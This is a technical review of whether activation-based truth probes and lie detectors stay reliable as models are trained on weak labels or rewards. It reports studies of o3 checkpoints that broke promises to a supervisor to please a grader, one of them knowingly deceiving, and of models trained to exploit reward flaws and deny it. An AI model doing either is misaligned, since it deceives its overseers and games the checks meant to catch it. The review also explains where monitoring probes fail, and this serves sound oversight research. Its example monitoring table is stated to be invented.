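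Direct comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They applied both methods to the same prompts with dozens of settings, to compare models that were equally good at the new task. Scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed after reinforcement learning.

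The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced itself. Suppose it gives two acceptable answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and unacceptable answers 0.5 in total. Keeping only the acceptable samples changes the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this new distribution q is from the original π₀:

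KL(q ‖ π₀) = Σ q log(q/π₀) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

No other distribution over the acceptable answers has a smaller divergence. Supervised training on demonstrations that always use the second answer would give a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution that always earns the reward.

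The KL divergence on the new task, with the two distributions swapped, also predicted how much a model forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Supervised training on answers from a reward-trained model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image classifier, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the model's original behaviour caused even less. So reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because of the answers the model learns from, and supervised training can have the same advantage.

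These rewards were all correct. With a faulty reward, even the closest solution may be far from the original model. If the grader accepts only one false answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the necessary change is again 0.69. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the change is log 100, or 4.6. On-policy training also makes an unlikely false answer hard to learn, because the model rarely samples it. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, whereas training on a false label pushes the model towards that answer every time. Faulty rewards should therefore mostly strengthen errors that the model is already likely to produce.

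Developers often add a penalty on distance from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence over whole answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) · exp(R/β)

where R is the expected reward. Suppose a bluff earns 0.12 more than an honest answer. With β at 0.1, the penalty limits the increase in the bluff's odds to a factor of 3.3. With β at 0.001, the factor is e¹²⁰, so the penalty offers practically no protection. *Honesty Is a Race* used a coefficient of 0.001, although it calculated the penalty by token, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Such a penalty also applies to the model's output probabilities and places no direct limit on changes to its activations.

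Other work complicates the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning, but its simplified calculations suggest that supervised training can cause less forgetting if the starting model mostly gives one kind of answer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forgetting from supervised training depended on which model wrote the demonstrations. Demonstrations from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 than in another Qwen3 model, and the supervised Qwen3 model scored higher than the reward-trained ones on one difficult science test.

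*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that supervised training on correct demonstrations can make a student lose accuracy just because it learns the teacher's style, while reward-based training keeps the student's error at zero. If this carries over to real models, some of the damage from weak labels could come from the style of the answers rather than their mistakes.

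The comparisons mostly measure outputs, which are a poor guide to the truth signal. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, the size of the activation change accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal structure of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that reinforcement learning on science questions preserved more of the attention heads the original model relied on, even when the outputs were no closer to the original's by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also improved the model less on the new task, so it may have preserved more heads partly because the model learned less.

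### Siding with the grader

A model trained on a reward for long enough might start to focus more on the grader than on the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

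Two copies of a checkpoint were fine-tuned on synthetic documents that made opposite claims. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which forced it to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

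| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Other tests used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often on average, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tests. The checkpoints' choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed much less.

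Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its rewards showed an average shift of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 in the original.

When the late o3 checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to act honestly. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model described its plan as deception and then carried it out. At least in that case, it still represented the difference between keeping and breaking its promise.

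But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour and did not fit a truth probe. The promise was in the model's context, and the model could keep it without knowing any facts about the world. A model could increasingly side with the grader, and this test would give the same result whether its factual knowledge stayed intact, moved or faded.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that linear probes on Claude Fable 5 distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. A refit truth probe could then track the grader's expected verdict instead of the truth, just as it can track a weak supervisor's answer.

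## Can checks of internal knowledge be relied on during weak-to-strong training?

A supervisor who cannot judge a model's answer might read its activations instead. Suppose engineers train a strong model to review programs, using their own labels, which miss certain security flaws. When the model calls a new program safe, the engineers cannot tell whether it is right. A truth probe might still give the statement "this program is safe" a low score, which would warn them to look again.

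A probe can check a model's internal knowledge during weak-to-strong training only if the truth signal survives training and the probe can still detect it. The engineers must also have fitted the probe to what is true rather than to what they believe, and they can fail to do this even when training leaves the truth signal intact.

### A probe that learns the supervisor's opinion

The engineers can supply trustworthy labels only for programs they understand, and on those programs their opinion is correct. The truth and "what the engineers would say" therefore match on every example they use to fit the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more programs of the same kind doesn't help, because a probe for either property would classify them correctly. On a program with a flaw the engineers miss, a probe for their opinion would give "safe" a high score.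 The engineers would see that the model and the probe agree and trust a wrong answer more than before.

A simple calculation shows which property such a probe is likely to follow. Suppose the truth of a statement moves a model's activation by a distance a along one direction, u, forwards if the statement is true and backwards if it is false. The supervisor's opinion moves the activation by b in the same way along v, a direction at right angles to u. If the probe's direction is the difference between the average true and average false activations on the trusted items, it is

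w = 2(a u + b v)

A true statement that the supervisor rejects then scores 2(a² − b²), and a false one that the supervisor accepts scores 2(b² − a²). Which one ranks higher depends on which signal is stronger. If a is 1 and b is 2, the true statement scores −6 and the false one scores 6.

Training on weak labels may well make b large, since the student lowers its loss by predicting the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues found that students did much better when random label flips replaced a supervisor's real mistakes at the same error rate, so the real mistakes must have contained patterns that the students could learn.

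The closest measurement of this problem tests models' judgements of their own answers. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only pairs where the model was confident in both judgements. The models rejected some of their own right answers and endorsed some of their wrong ones.

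Lu fitted a direction using only the correct labels, then tested it on a different subject, going from mathematics to film casts or the reverse. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that mistaken order. Adjusting for answer length and probability did not remove the underlying pattern. Lu also tried to isolate a direction for correctness by averaging out the model's judgement. On these same two kinds of answer in the other subject, that direction ranked right above wrong with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

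These conflicting answers were selected, so the figures don't show how often ordinary probes go wrong. Lu tested only directions built from averages, and a probe fitted for one task might do better. But even though all the labels he used for fitting were correct, the probes still followed an opinion that usually agreed with those labels.

### Finding items the supervisor gets wrong

The most direct remedy is to fit the probe partly on items where the supervisor is wrong and someone else knows the answer. Engineers could obtain such items by using programs whose flaws were discovered later, asking specialists to examine a small sample, or hiding evidence from the supervisor.

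A random sample of correctly labelled items may contain too few such errors. If the supervisor is wrong on a share q of the fitting items, the opinion's part of the probe's direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q, and a true statement that the supervisor rejects scores

2(a² − (1 − 2q)b²)

With a = 1, b = 2 and 20% errors, the score is still negative, at −2.8. It becomes positive once errors exceed 37.5% of the fitting set, and at 50% the opinion cancels out. Giving the error items extra weight has the same effect as collecting more of them, although a few heavily weighted items make the fit less stable. Logistic regression can work with a smaller share of error items because it fits a direction to classify all the items correctly instead of comparing averages.

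von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of remedy on other properties that a probe might confuse with truth. In one test, a model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so the true answer was the one that broke the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of eight earlier probes scored below 0.4. The eighth scored 0.956, but only because it ran backwards on most lies too.

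They then built a probe from simple facts plus questions where the model was instructed to answer falsely, labelling both possible answers by whether they were actually true. This probe scored 1.000 on the brackets test, compared with 0.105 for a similar probe built without these questions. It was also better at detecting falsehoods in the voices of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, with an AUROC of 0.976 compared with 0.885.

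The improvement on the characters is the more informative result because the added questions were designed to fix the brackets test. But that improvement depended on knowing which property to separate from truth. On Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three of the study's tests for confusion almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 on the characters when true and false answers followed the same prompt, so it must have been picking up some other property.

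Engineers at least know that their own opinions are a likely source of confusion, but they may still collect an unrepresentative sample of mistakes, because the errors specialists can find may differ from those nobody has found.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead varies the supervision and gives the model information about its quality during training, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it has encountered.

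### From easy items to hard ones

Engineers with no examples of their own labeling mistakes could fit a probe on easy items and apply it to hard ones. This worked fairly well in the "quirky" models, which gave false answers when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. But the supervisor's opinion matches the truth on easy items, so a probe fit on them could track either one, and the method works only if the probe happens to track the truth.

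Reading earlier layers may make a check more likely to recover the truth rather than the trained answer, as it did in the quirky models and in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. But choosing a reliable layer with confidence again requires some items on which the truth and the trained answer differ.

Results on harder material are mixed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that nobody knows how well methods that rely on human labels will generalise to questions too hard for people to answer.

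Lie detectors also struggle with unfamiliar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a conversation and decide whether the assistant had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and longer training did not close the gap. These detectors read text rather than activations, and their labels were noisy, as a stronger judge changed about a quarter of them.

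In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also tested activation probes. They trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models mentioned it in their written reasoning. They fitted two kinds of probe separately on each model, using lies that a prompt had asked for. The probes' median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) was 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.65 and 0.52 on the trained concealment.

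One of the two probes still worked well when a prompt, rather than training, made the model conceal the user's gender, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's drop in performance. The other did poorly in both cases, so it probably couldn't detect this kind of lie even before fine-tuning. The same comparison is needed whenever a probe fails after training, to tell whether the training caused the failure.

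### Doing without labels

Unsupervised methods try to avoid the problem by using no labels at all. In 2022, Collin Burns and others introduced the best known, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and fits a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair is

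[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Researchers hoped that few properties other than truth would behave so consistently.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The probe assigns 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text when a question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The supervisor's opinion is one such property, because a supervisor who accepts one answer in a pair rejects the other. The proof shows that such probes exist, but does not show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

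Experiments suggested that training often finds something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, after the review and proposed answer. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50%, and many of the resulting probes had learned to detect the added word. A probe fitted with correct labels still worked, so the right information was present but less prominent.

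When the prompt instead included the opinion of an expert called Alice, the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion. They may only have detected whether the word she gave matched the proposed answer. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering incorrectly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the answer she would give on new company texts, although all the CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

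Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that test for consistency to have the same problem as CCS, because any person's coherent beliefs will satisfy most such tests. They doubt that a model would represent few enough sets of coherent beliefs for people to examine each one and pick out the model's own, since predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the views of many political groups, cultures and individuals.

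*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that did much better on ordinary tests. The method searches for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for logical contradictions. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for school mathematics and common misconceptions. The method was 80% accurate at judging which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. It did no better than chance when the researchers had an undisclosed preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference.

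The search used pretrained models, before training on weak labels could have strengthened their representation of a supervisor's opinion. This timing probably matters, because a supervisor with consistent misconceptions would also produce labels that can be predicted from one another.

Canavan and colleagues, one of whom had worked on that method, then tested a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard techniques under worse conditions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. On statements by politicians and other public figures, the results of nearly all the methods matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt included a question about correctness. Their confidence was about as high on political values as on mathematics.

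Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy items to an unsupervised method, helped only in some cases. The study used a less compute-intensive substitute for the search by Wen and colleagues and did not test weak-to-strong training. Its evidence still counts against using any of these methods as the only safeguard, because someone without correct labels would not notice if the method failed.

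### When a probe is only better calibrated

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output without revealing anything that the model conceals. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the answers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small models by current standards. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on three sets of questions. The last column combines the output's probabilities with the probe's.

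| Questions | Output | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| School science | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a well-calibrated probe gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. The models' outputs were often confident where the probes were unsure, and cases where both were confident but disagreed were rare in two of the three sets. On the science questions, the probes did better on some items and the outputs on others, which is why combining them helped.

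The comparison also favoured the probes, which learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two sets and lost by 1.7 on a third. Before treating a gap between probe and output as hidden knowledge, a supervisor should use the same labelled examples to improve the output, at least by adjusting its cutoff. Cases where the probe and the output confidently disagree are better evidence of masking than a difference in average accuracy.

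Calibration also affects whether a working probe is useful. One probe that Cooney and colleagues tested on trained concealment ranked lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its cutoff gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, which is close to chance. Sturgeon and colleagues found that moving a truth probe from plain text to a chat format shifted its scores but not its direction, so they reported differences between scores rather than absolute values. A supervisor who wants probabilities has to recalibrate the probe with labelled items each time the model or the format changes.

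### Monitoring a run with 1,000 items

Suppose the engineers have 500 true and 500 false statements about programs, all verified by specialists, and keep them out of training. The engineers themselves would mislabel 100 of the true statements and 100 of the false ones. At each checkpoint, they measure the model's accuracy on the 1,000 statements and apply a frozen probe. They also fit a new probe on a separate set of correctly labelled statements, 20% of which the engineers would have mislabelled.

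The numbers below are invented. Each comes with its standard error, and a range of two standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95% of the time.

| Training steps | Output accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refit probe, AUROC | Refit probe on the supervisor's 200 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 ± 0.009 | 0.95 ± 0.007 | 0.95 ± 0.007 | 0.95 ± 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 ± 0.012 | 0.94 ± 0.008 | 0.95 ± 0.007 | 0.94 ± 0.018 |
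| 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.013 | 0.68 ± 0.017 | 0.93 ± 0.008 | 0.90 ± 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 ± 0.013 | 0.52 ± 0.018 | 0.81 ± 0.014 | 0.02 ± 0.010 |

For an accuracy p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.013 for an accuracy of 0.80. The standard errors for AUROC come from a standard approximation that uses the AUROC and the numbers of true and false items.

After 1,000 steps, the model has learned most of the engineers' mistakes, but the frozen and refit probes both detect the truth signal about as well as before. This is masking, which means the signal is still present but the model's answers no longer depend on it. The engineers can keep using the frozen probe. By 10,000 steps, the frozen probe has lost most of its accuracy while the refit probe works, so the signal has rotated and the engineers have to switch to the refit probe.

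At 100,000 steps, the refit probe tracks the engineers' answers rather than the truth. On the statements the engineers got wrong, it ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one, as the last column shows. Its overall score of 0.81 could be mistaken for a weakened truth signal, but a probe that tracked only the engineers' answers would score 0.80, because they are right on 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones.

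That result doesn't yet show that the truth representation was erased. The engineers should refit the probe on a set in which they got half the items wrong, so that it can't separate true from false by tracking their opinion. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on the items they got wrong would mean that a fainter truth signal had survived. If stronger probes at several layers also stay near 0.5, erasure becomes the more likely explanation. Output accuracy would not have shown any of this, because it barely changes after the first 1,000 steps.

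Because the engineers use the same statements each time, they can judge whether a small change in accuracy could be chance by counting the answers that changed in each direction. If 30 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 0.010 with a standard error of about 0.007, so the drop could easily be chance.

Related statements also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Lu handled this by resampling whole questions, so that answers to the same question stayed together. If the 1,000 statements came in pairs about the same program, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results in each pair, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 22% larger.

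The number of supervisor errors matters most, because with 20 errors instead of 200, an AUROC of 0.90 on those items would have a standard error of about 0.07.

### What can go wrong after a check has passed

A probe that passes on these statements may still fail on programs that the specialists could not assess either. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in all such tests. To show that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers need a way to detect that belief, so their test cases exclude models whose beliefs nobody can detect.

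The probe might also accurately detect a belief that is wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes detect what a model believes, since their scores on its own answers predicted whether it would retract them. Training on a misconception can change what the model believes, and a warning may not undo the change. When Slocum and colleagues told models that their fine-tuning had included false facts, truth-probe scores fell less for falsehoods implanted through documents than for those that came only from a prompt.

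Even a probe that works may raise too many false alarms to support firm conclusions. On one of the strongest models Cooney and colleagues tested, the best single-layer detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. If it caught 91% of lies and wrongly flagged 9% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 were a lie, then among 10,000 answers it would flag 91 lies and 891 honest answers. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Such a detector can still help people decide what to investigate, which Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope" for lie detectors. They consider the "strong hope", making confident claims about what a model believes, far out of reach for current methods.

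All of this concerns training on bad labels. Training a model directly against a check is different because the loss then rewards changes that alter the check's result.

### Keeping a copy of the original model

The engineers could also save a copy of the model before training it on weak labels, and question the copy instead. Later training doesn't change the copy, so it can't erase what the copy knows or make a probe fitted on it go out of date. The engineers could also use the copy to map the trained model's activations back to the original ones, as Dingeto did to restore frozen probes.

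The copy lacks anything the model has learned since the copy was made, including the improvement in probe accuracy that Burns and colleagues found after fine-tuning on weak labels. Students can also learn new facts from a weaker supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted training questions by whether the weak supervisor, and a strong model trained on correct labels, could answer them. The students' fit to these questions came at least as much from knowledge only the supervisor had as from knowledge the strong model already had. On new questions, the students were still more like the strong model than like the supervisor.

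A copy of a model saved before later training also contains no information about what that training changed. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, used a Llama 3.3 70B model that others had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to deny doing so. For example, one flaw favoured answers that mentioned the populations of countries. An unmodified Llama flagged 46.1% of the answers that exploited a flaw and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean answers. Dietz and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on the exploiting model that is switched off while the model answers and switched on to review the answer. With the adapter on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and wrongly flagged 4.7% of clean answers.

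Some of that difference may come from the adapter's training as a reviewer, which the unmodified model lacked. But the adapter's written reviews often described the invented flaws, which appeared in none of its training examples, so it must have drawn on what the exploiting model had learned.

A supervisor can fit one probe on the copy of the original model and another on the trained model, then look for statements on which the probes confidently disagree. The model may have learned something new about such a statement, or the weak labels may have overwritten a fact it knew. The disagreement does not show which of these happened, but it gives specialists a short list of statements to check. A low learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the original weights should keep the list shorter. The list will miss any misconception that the original model already shared with its supervisor,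 because both probes would give the same wrong reading.
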